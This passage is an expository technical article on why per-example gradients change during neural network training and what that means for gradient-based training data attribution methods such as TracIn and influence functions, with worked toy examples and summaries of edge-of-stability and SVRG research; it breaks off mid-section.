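# The instability of per-example gradients in neural network training, and what it means for attributing behaviour to single data points

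## What a per-example gradient is and how it is used to credit training data

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to something the trained model does, such as a classification, an answer or a tendency to comply with harmful requests. Many attribution methods for large language models start from the per-example gradient, which is the direction in which a single training example would push the model's parameters. For example, *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compares these gradients to trace a loss of safe behaviour back to training documents, and it builds on a method that has already been applied to models with 70 billion parameters. A per-example gradient has a clear meaning when it is computed, but it changes as training goes on, and attribution scores usually rely on gradients from a few points in training, sometimes only one.

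### Parameters, loss and training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which we write together as one long vector θ. Training starts from random values of θ and adjusts them gradually to reduce the loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on an example and low when it does well. For a language model, the loss is low when the model gives high probability to the words that actually come next.

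The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so a small move the opposite way lowers the loss. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that each step of the usual training algorithms requires calculating a gradient. Computing it over the whole training set at every step would take too much computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random group of examples, called a mini-batch. It averages their gradients and moves the parameters θ a short way against the average. The learning rate η controls the size of this move.

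A training run is one complete pass through this process, with its own starting values and order of examples. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Engineers usually save copies of θ, called checkpoints, during the run. Many models are trained twice, first on a very large general dataset and then, in a stage called fine-tuning, on a smaller, more specific one.

### What one step on one example does

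Write L_i(θ) for the loss on training example i. The per-example gradient is its derivative with respect to all the parameters:

g_i(θ) = ∇L_i(θ)

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, call this vector "the basic object of gradient-based attribution". Now take a query q, meaning the test example or behaviour whose origin someone wants to trace, with loss L_q and gradient g_q. One SGD step on example i alone moves the parameters from θ to θ − η g_i(θ). If the step is short, the loss on the query changes by the slope of L_q times the distance moved:

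change in L_q ≈ −η g_q(θ)·g_i(θ)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. If the gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive and training on i lowers the loss on q. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative and training on i raises that loss.

A model with two parameters illustrates this. The model outputs θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and the loss is half the squared error. Example i has input (1, 2) and target 3; the query has input (2, 1) and target 4. At θ = (1, 0) the model outputs 1 for the example and 2 for the query, so both outputs are too low by 2. The gradients are g_i = (−2, −4) and g_q = (−4, −2), and their dot product is 8 + 8 = 16. With η = 0.01, the formula predicts that one step on i will lower the query's loss by 0.16. The step moves θ to (1.02, 0.04), and the query's loss falls from 2 to 1.8432, a drop of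 0.1568. For a step ten times as long, the formula predicts a drop of 1.6, but the loss falls by only 1.28. The predictions are off because the query's loss is curved, so its slope changes along the step.

### TracIn: adding up the steps

Training consists of many such steps, so the obvious way to credit example i is to add up its contributions. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) start with the ideal case where each step uses one example. The influence of i on q is then the total fall in the query's loss over all the steps that used i. The influences of all training examples therefore sum exactly to the fall in the query's loss between the start and the end of training. When a step uses a mini-batch of b examples, each example gets a 1/b share of the first-order change.

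Computing this in full would mean replaying the run with every intermediate θ at hand. The practical version, and the one people usually mean by TracIn, uses saved checkpoints θ₁, …, θ_K instead:

TracIn(i, q) = Σ_k η_k g_i(θ_k)·g_q(θ_k)

Here η_k is the learning rate between checkpoints k−1 and k. The formula assumes that training uses each example once between consecutive checkpoints, and it uses the parameters at the next checkpoint in place of those at which the model was trained on example i. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues compared the first-order estimate for each step with the actual change in loss and found a correlation of 0.978. This is good evidence for the one-step formula, but it does not test the substitution of checkpoints, because they computed the gradients at the parameters where each step took place.

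Later work has modified this calculation. LESS, a method for choosing fine-tuning data that Kim and colleagues examine, replaces the dot product with the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so that long answers do not dominate just because their gradients are larger. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) computes TracIn from the final checkpoint alone.

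### The influence function: removing an example at the end

The other standard score answers a counterfactual question: what would the model be like without example i? Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought into deep learning a tool that statisticians had worked out decades earlier. The derivation is short. Suppose training has reached the minimum of the average loss over n examples, so that the average gradient is zero. Give example i a little extra weight ε. The minimum shifts, and at the new minimum the average gradient plus ε g_i must again be zero. Differentiating this condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

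H (dθ/dε) + g_i = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ g_i

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Removing an example amounts to setting ε = −1/n. The loss on the query therefore changes, on removal of i, by about

(1/n) g_q·H⁻¹g_i

As with TracIn, a positive value means that the example helped.

The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other examples constrain the parameters. In a direction where the average loss curves steeply, they constrain the parameters tightly, so removing one example causes little change. In a flat direction, the same gradient moves the parameters further. Suppose the two gradients in the example above came from a minimum where the average loss curves four times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second (H has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere). The first parameter's contribution would then fall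 from 8 in the plain dot product to 2, while the second's would stay at 8.

The derivation requires a loss that is twice differentiable and strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and training must have reached that point. Logistic regression meets these conditions, and Koh and Liang found that the predicted effects of removal closely matched the actual effects in that case. Neural networks do not meet them. The explainer *Influence functions* lists the two usual problems: H may have no inverse, and developers often stop training before the gradient reaches zero. The common fix is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of H. With damping, Koh and Liang still got a correlation of 0.86 on a small convolutional network that had not converged. I would not rely on that number for the present question, though, because they tested removal by continuing from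 the already trained parameters for 30,000 steps, so the two models they compared shared almost all of their training history.

### How researchers judge the scores

The most direct standard is the leave-one-out effect, which is the difference in the model's output on the query between training on all the data and training again without example i. *STRIDE* (2026) defines the exact effect this way, under full retraining. Measuring it for every example in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images with 50,000 training examples, would take 50,000 retrainings even if training had no randomness. Pruthi and colleagues also point out that if the data contain two copies of an example, removing either one may change nothing, although the pair matters a great deal.

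*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower variant, the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect, which drops the example from a single update and keeps the run's starting point and data order the same. This measures the example's effect in one particular run, which may differ from the general effect estimated by full retraining with new seeds.

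Most recent work uses the linear datamodeling score (LDS). *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to avoid removing examples one at a time. Computing the LDS takes four steps.

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, each containing the same fraction of it.
2. Retrain the model on every subset and record its output on the query.
3. Predict each of those outputs by adding up the influence scores of the examples in the subset.
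4. Compute the rank correlation between predictions and outputs, then average over queries.

A score of 1 means that the summed influence scores put the retrained models in the right order, and 0 means the order is no better than chance. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets in its evaluation and retrained on each several times with different seeds.

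An LDS is a rank correlation, which, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes, cannot show whether predicted changes have the right magnitude. It also evaluates sums of scores over large groups. Errors in individual scores can cancel in a sum over thousands of examples, so a good LDS does not establish that any one example's score is right.

Randomness in retraining also lowers the LDS. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured the variance in outputs due to the seed and divided it by the variance due to the choice of subset. The median ratio over queries was 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, against 0.19 and 0.39 for two language tasks. If the ratio is λ and each subset is retrained R times, the measured correlation (unranked) equals the true one divided by √(1 + λ/R).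 At λ = 3.43, a method that predicted the average outcome perfectly would get about 0.48 with one retraining per subset and 0.77 with five. A low LDS on CIFAR-10 is therefore partly due to retraining noise.

### The assumption under both scores

TracIn and the influence function estimate different things, but both compute g_i at one setting of the parameters and use it at another. TracIn computes it at a checkpoint and applies it to an earlier training step. The influence function computes it at the end of training and applies it to a model trained without the example, whose parameters may be different. The substitution is harmless only if g_i stays nearly the same as the parameters move between the two settings. A gradient computed at an earlier checkpoint and reused later is called a stale gradient, and a late gradient used in place of an early one can be inaccurate for the same reason.

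In the two-parameter model, the credit an example receives depends heavily on the parameters at which the gradients are computed. Take two steps on example i from θ = (1, 0), with the deliberately large learning rate of 0.1. The example's gradient is (−2, −4) at the start, (−1, −2) after one step and (−0.5, −1) after two. The query's loss falls by 1.68 over the two steps. Adding up the dot products at the parameters where each step took place gives 2.08, which is somewhat too high. Using the starting gradients for both steps gives 3.2, and using the final gradients for both gives 0.32, about a fifth of the true fall. The calculation involves no randomness, and all three estimates use the same formula for a single step.

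Real networks are trained with much shorter steps, but very many of them. Deng and colleagues find that the error of first-order estimates depends on both the learning rate and the number of steps remaining. They also find a separate error that arises because existing formulas of this kind assume plain SGD, while most modern models are trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step and carries over momentum from past gradients. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, object to treating influence as static and argue that an example's influence can change sign during training.

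### Three kinds of variation

People who work with per-example gradients often call them noisy. The word covers at least three different things.

Different examples have different gradients at the same parameters. In the two-parameter model at θ = (1, 0), the training example has gradient (−2, −4) and the query has gradient (−4, −2). Because of this spread, a mini-batch gradient is only an estimate of the gradient over the full dataset, and larger batches reduce the error. Kim and colleagues use a simple model in which each example's gradient is a signal common to its dataset plus independent noise. What counts as noise depends on the question. Someone choosing a dataset may want to average out the differences between examples, but someone tracing a behaviour to one document is interested in the part of the gradient that is peculiar to that document.

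A single example's gradient varies between parameter settings. The gradient of example i went from (−2, −4) to (−0.5, −1) in two steps because θ moved. Repeating the calculation at the same θ would give the same vector, so in this sense the variation is not noise. It can look like noise to someone who has only three checkpoints out of many thousands of steps, and a larger mini-batch does not reduce it.

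*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats training as drawing one model from a distribution, because the same data with a different starting point or batch order will generally produce a different model. The gradient of an example also differs between runs because the parameters do. In the toy model, g_i would have started at (−3, −6) if the run had begun at (0, 0) instead of (1, 0). Removing the same example can also affect the finished model differently from one run to another, so even a perfect step-by-step record of g_i in one run would not show what effect the example would have had in another.

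The literature does not always separate these sources of variation. Vary and colleagues are more careful than most, and distinguish the randomness of retraining from the randomness of the attribution method. But their second category includes both the choice of checkpoint and the randomness of the trained model that the scores come from. This grouping is sensible for estimating an LDS, but someone deciding whether to save more checkpoints or train more models would want to know the two quantities separately.

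## Why one example's gradient changes when the parameters move

In a linear model such as θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, an example's gradient is its error times its input. The input never changes, so during training the gradient can shrink, grow or reverse, but it stays on the same line. In a neural network, the slope of the output with respect to the parameters takes the place of the input, and that slope depends on the parameters, so it changes during training along with the error.

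### The per-example Hessian

Suppose the parameters move from θ to θ + δ. The second derivatives of L_i are the slopes of the gradient's entries. Put together in a matrix H_i, the per-example Hessian, they give a first-order estimate of the new gradient:

g_i(θ + δ) ≈ g_i(θ) + H_i δ

When the parameters move by δ, the gradient of example i changes from g_i to approximately g_i + H_i δ, where H_i is the Hessian of that example's loss. This estimate is exact if the loss is quadratic in the parameters. Otherwise H_i changes along the way, and on a smooth loss the error of the estimate grows with the square of the distance. The old gradient is a good substitute for the new one only while H_i δ is small compared with g_i. Even a small move can make H_i δ too large if the loss curves sharply in the direction of the move or if g_i was already small.

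The chain rule splits H_i into two parts. Write f_i for the model's output on example i and ℓ for the loss as a function of that output. Then g_i = ℓ′ ∇f_i, and differentiating once more gives

H_i = ℓ″ ∇f_i ∇f_iᵀ + ℓ′ ∇²f_i

For the squared loss ½(f − y)², ℓ′ is the error f − y, and ℓ″ is 1. The first term, called the Gauss–Newton part, contains only the model's slope. It gives the change in the gradient due to the changing error, with the slope held fixed. The second term gives the change due to the changing slope, with the error held fixed. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, point out that the second term vanishes once the model fits the data exactly, and that many researchers drop it for that reason. They argue that this is a mistake, because the second term is the only part of the Hessian that contains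 second derivatives of the model.

Language models do not fit their training data exactly, and there is indirect evidence that the second, error-weighted term persists in them. With squared loss or cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers and language models), the Gauss–Newton term has no negative curvature, so any negative curvature must come from the error-weighted term. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 pre-training runs, with models of up to 787 million parameters, and consistently found negative curvature. After the opening phase of training, it was at most a tenth as large as the steepest positive curvature. They measured the loss over the whole dataset, but single examples must on average have at least as much negative curvature, since averaging Hessians can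 cancel it but not add to it.

### A network with two parameters

A gradient can reverse direction even in a very small network. One example is f = v·relu(u·x), where relu leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. The loss is ½(f − y)², with input x = 10, target y = 1, and parameters u = 0.05 and v = 1.

The hidden unit and the network both output 0.5, so the error is −0.5. The slope of the output with respect to (u, v) is (10, 0.5). Multiplying the error by this slope gives the gradient (−5, −0.25).

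Raising u by 0.06, about 6 per cent of the length of the parameter vector, changes the output to 1.1 and the error to +0.1. The slope becomes (10, 1.1) and the gradient becomes (1, 0.11), which is at an angle of 177 degrees to the old gradient. A training step based on the old gradient would raise both parameters, while one based on the new gradient would lower both.

The entries of the Hessian at the starting point are as follows.

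| | u with u | u with v | v with v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope part | 100 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Error part | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| H_i | 100 | 0 | 0.25 |

Multiplying H_i by the move (0.06, 0) gives (6, 0), so the predicted gradient is (1, −0.25). The first entry is exactly right, but the second has the wrong sign. With v = 1, the second entry of the true gradient is (f − 1)·f, which has its minimum at f = 0.5. The slope there is zero, so the linear estimate predicts no change, while the actual change is +0.36. The estimate still predicts the gradient's reversal because the first entry is much larger than the second, and it misses the final direction by about 20 degrees. A longer move, or entries closer in size, would make the estimate much less useful.

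The direction of the move matters more than its length. If v rises by 0.06 instead of u, the gradient becomes (−4.98, −0.235), and its direction barely changes. A random move in a model with billions of parameters would mostly miss the few directions in which a given example's loss is steep, but training moves the parameters along gradients, including those of the example itself and of others like it. One SGD step on this example with a learning rate of 0.012 raises u by 0.06 and v by 0.003, which is almost exactly the move that reversed the gradient.

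### Fitting an example and overshooting it

The gradient reversed because the error passes through zero at u = 0.1. The network fits the example at that point, so the gradient is zero, and it points in opposite directions on either side. The slope part of H_i still has an entry of 100 for u there. The gradient of a well-fitted example is therefore small but changes quickly as the parameters move, and any update from other examples that moves the output past the target will reverse it.

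This depends on the loss. Suppose the same network produces a score for a yes/no question whose answer is yes, and trains with cross-entropy. The model's probability for the right answer can approach 1 but never pass it, so the error never changes sign. Raising u from 0.05 to 0.11 then takes the gradient from (−3.8, −0.19) to (−2.5, −0.27). It loses a third of its length and turns by only three degrees. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, describe the same contrast in larger networks: under squared loss the gradients of confidently classified examples persist, whereas under cross-entropy they fade as the model learns the examples. (Label smoothing, a common variant of cross-entropy that sets the target a little below 1, makes overshooting possible again.)

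When there are many outputs, the cross-entropy gradient is a sum of each output's slope with respect to the parameters, weighted by that output's error. Its direction can therefore change even if the slopes stay the same, because some errors shrink sooner than others. For a document in a language model, the gradient is also a sum over all the words or word pieces the model has to predict. Once the model predicts the easy words well, the hard ones make up most of the document's gradient, and its direction changes.

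### Kinks

Lowering u by 0.06 instead of raising it makes the input to the hidden unit negative, so the unit outputs zero and the gradient is (0, 0). The Hessian at the starting point predicts (−11, −0.25). The gradient grows towards (−10, 0) as u falls towards zero, then drops abruptly to (0, 0). The prediction fails because the expansion in H_i assumes a smooth loss, and this loss has a kink at u = 0.

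Dauphin and colleagues explain the problem with the second derivative using a smooth version of ReLU with an adjustable sharpness β, which bends only within about 1/β of zero. As β grows, the bend gets narrower and the second derivative within it gets larger, so the area under the second derivative stays at 1. ReLU is the limit, where all the bending happens at a single point. Software sets the second derivative to zero there, so the computed Hessian of a ReLU network doesn't show which units are about to switch, however close they are.

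*Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) derives what remains in the error part for a two-layer ReLU network with squared loss, in a region where no unit switches. This remainder links only weights in different layers, and its size is at most the length of the error times the length of the input. The network above reaches that bound, because the two entries of −5 are each the error of −0.5 times the input of 10.

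The missing information has practical effects. Dauphin and colleagues trained image classifiers with an added penalty on the length of the gradient, which makes the updates depend on the Hessian. Without the penalty, networks using ReLU and GELU, a smooth activation function, both reached 76.8 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. As the penalty grew stronger, the GELU network improved and the ReLU network got worse. The penalty worked better when they gave ReLU an artificial second derivative, and worse when they removed GELU's. These experiments tested a training method, not attribution, but the same gap affects anyone who uses a computed Hessian to correct an old gradient.

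In a large network, one unit switching on or off usually changes a small share of the gradient's entries. The total effect depends on how many units switch together. Smooth activations spread the change over a range of parameter values rather than removing it, so it can at least appear in derivatives.

### Large learning rates

The learning rate scales how far the parameters move in a step, and in practice it is often large enough to make the gradient flip back and forth. Along a direction in which the loss is quadratic with curvature a, the gradient is a times the distance from the minimum. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies that distance, and so the gradient, by 1 − ηa. If ηa is between 1 and 2, each step overshoots the minimum, so the gradient changes sign and shrinks; if ηa is above 2, it changes sign and grows.

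In the small network, the curvature along u is 100, so a learning rate of 0.012 multiplies the gradient's first entry by −0.2, taking it from −5 to 1 as before. Above a learning rate of 0.02, the oscillation should grow. At 0.025, the first step moves u to 0.175 and the second moves it to −0.016, where the hidden unit switches off and the gradient becomes zero and stays there.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that training moves towards this threshold by itself. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from the entire training set and so has no mini-batch noise. The steepest curvature of the loss tended to rise until it reached 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value for most of the remaining training. They named this regime the edge of stability.

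In their main example, a small network trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a learning rate of 0.01, the curvature climbed to the threshold of 200. The parameters then began to swing back and forth along the steepest direction, further each time, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. The run would have diverged on a quadratic loss surface, but here it recovered and the loss kept falling unevenly. According to a later theory, which Kwag and colleagues use, it recovered because curvature varies from place to place, so the swings slowly push the parameters towards flatter regions.

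Using a learning rate small enough to avoid oscillation can greatly increase the number of training steps. Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG image network on CIFAR-10 with steps this small, and the steepest curvature of its loss rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping the curvature below the stability threshold throughout would have taken at least 16,622 steps, while training at the edge of stability with a learning rate of 0.16 took 329.

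If the parameters swing between +c and −c along a steep direction q, a single example's gradient alternates too, changing by about 2c·H_i q from one step to the next, where H_i is the Hessian of that example's loss. The change is small for examples whose loss is nearly flat along q. An example that contributes much of the curvature along q can have a quite different gradient at two neighbouring steps, even though the model's overall performance is almost the same.

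Ordinary training uses mini-batches, and Cohen and colleagues report that the steepest curvature does not settle at a fixed value under SGD. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) uses a measure better suited to mini-batch training, the curvature of the mini-batch's loss along the mini-batch's own gradient. For plain SGD, when the loss is locally close to quadratic, a value above 2/η is enough to push the parameters out of their current region.

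Cai and colleagues tested the threshold directly in language models. They took a checkpoint, replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation (adding a term to cancel the negative curvature), and simulated further training at various learning rates. In a typical case, the simulation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times. Many of the runs were therefore close to the threshold, but not once the learning rate had fallen far enough or when the batches were small.

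In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) disagree about small batches. They varied the batch size and learning rate together in a 150-million-parameter language model, and concluded that most training takes place at an edge of stability whatever the batch size. In their account, sampling noise sets the limit when batches are small. The two teams use different quadratic approximations, which may explain part of the disagreement. The disagreement would matter for attribution mainly because steps near a noise-driven limit would make gradients change irregularly, whereas full-batch training makes them alternate.

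### Groups of examples with opposing gradients

Some examples contribute far more to these oscillations than others. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2024) trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and recorded the loss on every training image at every step. They picked out the images whose loss had just risen or fallen the most and sorted them by eye into groups of twenty.

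The groups came in pairs, such as planes against a blue sky and other things against a blue sky. Early in training, the network easily learned that sky suggests a plane, which helped with the first group and hurt with the second. Later it overshot in one direction, labelling every image with sky as a plane, and in the next step it overshot in the other. The loss on the two groups alternated with growing amplitude until the loss on the whole training set spiked. The same thing happened with cars and trucks, which share wheels and headlights, and with frogs and other things on grass. In text, Rosenfeld and Risteski found a pair of groups in which a colon is followed by a new line in one and by the word "the" in the other.

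In a simple example, a model has a single weight w, and its score for "plane" is 10w whenever the image contains sky. We train it with cross-entropy on two images, one of a plane and one of a bird, both against the sky.

| w | Gradient for the plane | Gradient for the bird | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −7.3 | 2.7 | −4.6 |
| 0 | −5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −2.7 | 7.3 | 4.6 |

At w = 0 the two gradients cancel, and the loss on each image is 0.69. Moving w to 0.1 lowers the plane's loss to 0.31 and raises the bird's to 1.31, and moving it to −0.1 does the reverse. The losses are this sensitive because of the factor of 10. A feature that strongly activates the network turns a small change in a weight into a large change in the output.

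The paired groups are extreme cases of a wider pattern in which the loss on about half of all training images rose at each step. The changes had a mean just below zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5, so the average loss fell steadily while individual losses moved much more in both directions. If an image's loss rises by a similar amount, from 0.5 to 0.9, the probability that the model assigns to the wrong classes rises from 0.39 to 0.59, and the gradient grows by about half even if the slope of the model does not change.

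Rosenfeld and Risteski selected images by how much their loss changed, which guarantees that the selected images have unstable losses. Stronger evidence comes from three measures that played no part in the selection: the length of each group's gradients, the steepest curvature of the individual losses, and their curvature along the steepest direction of the total loss. All three were consistently much larger than for random images. Rosenfeld and Risteski also trained a VGG network with mini-batches of 128 and saw the same opposing movements, though these no longer alternated at every step. They conjecture that such pairs of opposing groups cause the edge of stability. They also found opposing groups when fitting a smooth curve to evenly spaced points, a dataset with no obvious outliers, which suggests that what counts as an outlier depends on the features inside the network.

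Kwag and colleagues avoided selection by measuring all 10,000 images in a two-class CIFAR-10 task to see how closely each image's gradient lined up with the steepest direction of the loss. Before training reached the edge of stability, this alignment had almost nothing to do with how far the image was from the centre of its class (a rank correlation of −0.11). At the edge, images farther from the centre tended to line up more closely, but the correlation was moderate (0.39) and there were many exceptions.

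Unusual examples must also form a group with something in common to set the whole network oscillating. Another experiment moved a group of images far from their class centre, either all in one shared direction or each in a random direction. The group's influence on the steepest curvature was an order of magnitude smaller when the directions were random. An isolated unusual example may still have a large and erratic gradient of its own.

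### Gradients that depend on more than the example

So far we have treated g_i as a function of the parameters alone. Several common training techniques make it depend on other things too, so an example can have many gradients at the same θ.

Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations using their mean and spread over the current mini-batch. Suppose a unit's activation is 3 for example i, and the batch contains one other example. If the other activation is 1, the mean is 2 and the spread is 1, so the normalised value for i is +1. If the other activation is 5, the normalised value is −1. A ReLU that follows will be on in the first case and off in the second, so the gradient for i differs even though the example and the parameters are the same. After training, the layer normally uses running averages in place of the batch's own statistics, so a gradient computed in that mode can differ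 from every gradient that occurred in training. Example i also affects the gradients of the other examples in its batch, and a method that treats its contribution as a separate term leaves out this effect.

Cohen and colleagues confirmed that networks with batch normalisation can still reach the edge of stability. Rosenfeld and Risteski conjecture that batch normalisation instead helps by weakening opposing signals, which smooths the path of training. Large language models mostly use layer normalisation, which works within each example and so does not make one example's gradient depend on the others in its batch.

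Dropout switches off a random selection of units at every step and scales up the others to compensate. In the two-parameter network at its starting point, a dropout rate of one half either doubles the hidden activation or sets it to zero. Doubling it gives an output of exactly 1, so the error and the gradient are both zero. Setting it to zero blocks the gradient. The gradient is therefore (0, 0) in both cases, whereas with dropout off it is (−5, −0.25). Both gradients are exactly zero only because of the numbers in this example, but the gradient with dropout off generally differs from the average of the gradients with dropout on.

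Data augmentation, such as random cropping or flipping of images, changes the input. The natural definition of g_i is then the average gradient over all the variants the model could have trained on, and the gradient from the original image is only one of those being averaged. Unlike the movement of θ, this variation is random in the ordinary sense, so averaging over repeated calculations with new random choices would reduce it.

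### Very wide networks

There is a limit in which most of these difficulties disappear. Replace the single hidden unit with m of them, each with its own random weights of ordinary size, and divide the sum by √m so that the output keeps its scale:

f = (1/√m) Σ_k v_k·relu(u_k·x)

The slope of the output, ∇f_i, has about the same length for every m, roughly 10 when x = 10. But the curvature of the output links each u_k only to its own v_k, with entries of x/√m, so the largest curvature is 10 with one unit and 0.1 with 10,000 units. A move of length 0.1 along the slope changes the output by about 1, which is usually enough to fit an example. In the wide network, this moves each parameter so little that ∇f_i stays practically constant, changing by at most 0.01 out of 10 as long as no units switch.

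Researchers describe this regime with the neural tangent kernel, which is the table of dot products ∇f_i·∇f_j for all pairs of inputs. When the kernel is constant, the error-weighted part of H_i vanishes and, for squared loss, the gradient follows

g_i(θ + δ) = (error + ∇f_i·δ) ∇f_i

Although the gradient of the output is fixed, the gradient of the loss shrinks as the network fits the example and reverses if the network overshoots the target. With several outputs, the loss gradient can also rotate, because the errors change at different rates. These changes are easy to correct for, using only the current errors and one stored set of output gradients.

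*On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020) proves that the tangent kernel is constant if and only if the model is linear in its parameters. It also shows that size alone does not make the kernel constant, since constancy holds for certain wide networks with a linear last layer but not for every infinitely wide network.

Real language models are some distance from this limit for most of their training. Meterez and colleagues saved a checkpoint at every tenth of a training run on 3 billion tokens. At each checkpoint, they replaced the model with its linear approximation, continued training, and measured how long the approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10 per cent. Starting a tenth of the way through the run, it stayed that accurate for at most 0.3 per cent of the training budget. This rose to between 1 and 2.3 per cent from the halfway point, and to about 10 per cent,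 the longest span they tested, from the last checkpoints.

Treating the slopes as fixed is therefore far more reasonable late in training than at the start. TRAK, the attribution method of Park and colleagues, relies on this when it linearises the finished model. But by the time of the late result, the learning rate had fallen towards a tenth of its peak, so the parameters were probably moving less. The comparison also uses the average loss on held-out text, which can match even where the gradients of individual examples do not.

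### When a sum is steadier than its members

Training follows the sum of many per-example gradients and usually works, which suggests that the sum is more stable than the individual gradients. In one sense it must be, because when the parameters move by δ, the average gradient changes by the average of the H_i δ, which cannot be longer than the individual changes are on average. But how much the sum's direction changes also depends on how much the gradients cancel when added.

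Suppose 100 examples have gradients that consist of a shared part of length 1, which stays fixed, and an individual part of length 3, which changes completely between two checkpoints, independently for each example. The cosine between each example's old and new gradients is about 0.1, so the two are nearly unrelated. When the 100 gradients are averaged, the individual parts shrink to a length of about 0.3, and the cosine rises to 0.92. The average gradient therefore has a stable direction, although hardly any of the individual gradients do. This is the favourable case, and it requires both a shared part and changes that are independent across examples.

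When two examples have opposing gradients, the sum can change sign even though each gradient keeps its own. In the table for the sky feature, a move from w = −0.1 to w = 0.1 changes the plane's gradient from −7.3 to −2.7 and the bird's from 2.7 to 7.3, so their sum goes from −4.6 to 4.6. The gradients largely cancel, but their changes add up because the slope part of the Hessian is never negative for the usual losses. Something similar happens near any minimum of the training loss. The gradients sum to zero at the minimum, so close to it their sum is small and a small move is enough to reverse it, even though the individual gradients may still be large.

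Fong and Yang (2026) observed such reversals in practice in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*. They trained several kinds of network with Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, using the full training set at each step. For long stretches, consecutive gradients of the total loss pointed in nearly opposite directions, yet the loss kept falling. One of the networks was GPT-2 medium, but they trained it on only 64 fixed sequences, which is very different from ordinary pre-training.

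Their explanation is that the parameters jump back and forth across a centre that itself moves slowly towards lower loss. When they evaluated the loss at the midpoint of two consecutive steps, the curve was smoother and usually lower. Averaging over neighbouring parameter values cancelled much of the oscillation, but adding more examples could not have removed it because the gradient already included the whole training set.

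## How fast per-example gradients change in real training runs

An early test of how long a per-example gradient stays accurate came from research on faster training. Stochastic variance reduced gradient (SVRG), an optimiser that Johnson and Zhang introduced in 2013, is designed to remove the mini-batch noise from SGD by subtracting an older gradient of the same example. The subtraction helps only if the older gradient is still accurate, so the remaining noise measures how much the gradients have changed.

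### SVRG and the correlation between old and new gradients

At regular intervals, SVRG stores a snapshot of the parameters, θ̃, and computes the average gradient over the whole training set there, ḡ(θ̃). Each later step on an example i then uses the update

θ ← θ − η [g_i(θ) − g_i(θ̃) + ḡ(θ̃)]

The last two terms cancel when averaged over all examples, so the step has the same average direction as plain SGD. The subtraction removes the difference between example i's gradient and the average gradient if that difference has not changed since the snapshot, but adds noise if it has.

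Let V be the variance of the current gradients over a random choice of example, summed over all parameters, and suppose the old gradients have the same variance. Let ρ be the correlation between old and new gradients, meaning their summed covariance divided by V. The average ḡ(θ̃) is the same for every example, so it adds no variance. The variance of the bracket is then V + V − 2ρV, and dividing by V gives

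SVRG variance / SGD variance = 2(1 − ρ)

Immediately after a snapshot, ρ is 1 and the ratio is 0. The two methods are equally noisy at ρ = 0.5, and a ratio of 2 means the old and new gradients are uncorrelated.

This correlation, ρ, is stricter than the average cosine between old and new gradients because it ignores what all the examples share. In the earlier example of 100 gradients with a fixed shared part and changing individual parts, the average cosine is about 0.1, but ρ is 0. ρ is more useful for attribution because the shared part adds the same amount to every example's dot product with a query, so it doesn't help distinguish the examples.

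### Four image classifiers

Defazio and Bottou (2018), in *On the Ineffectiveness of Variance Reduced Optimization for Deep Learning*, measured this ratio while training four networks on CIFAR-10. They used batches of 128, so an epoch (one pass through the 50,000 training images) took about 391 steps, and they took a new snapshot every epoch. Batches give the same ratio as single examples would, because averaging over a batch divides the variances and the covariance by the same number. (Batch normalisation complicates this slightly by linking the examples in a batch.)

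They also used the same random crop and flip for each image at the snapshot and at the later step, to make conditions as favourable to SVRG as they could. The ratios therefore mostly reflect how the parameters moved.

Two of the networks were small, a LeNet-5 with 62,000 parameters and a cut-down ResNet-18 with 69,000. In the first phase of training, SVRG's variance on LeNet-5 was between a quarter and a half of SGD's, depending on the time since the snapshot. That puts ρ between about 0.88 and 0.75. SVRG reduced variance less on the small ResNet, despite its similar size.

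The other two networks were a ResNet-110 with 1.7 million parameters and a DenseNet with 1.5 million. Their gradients went stale much faster:

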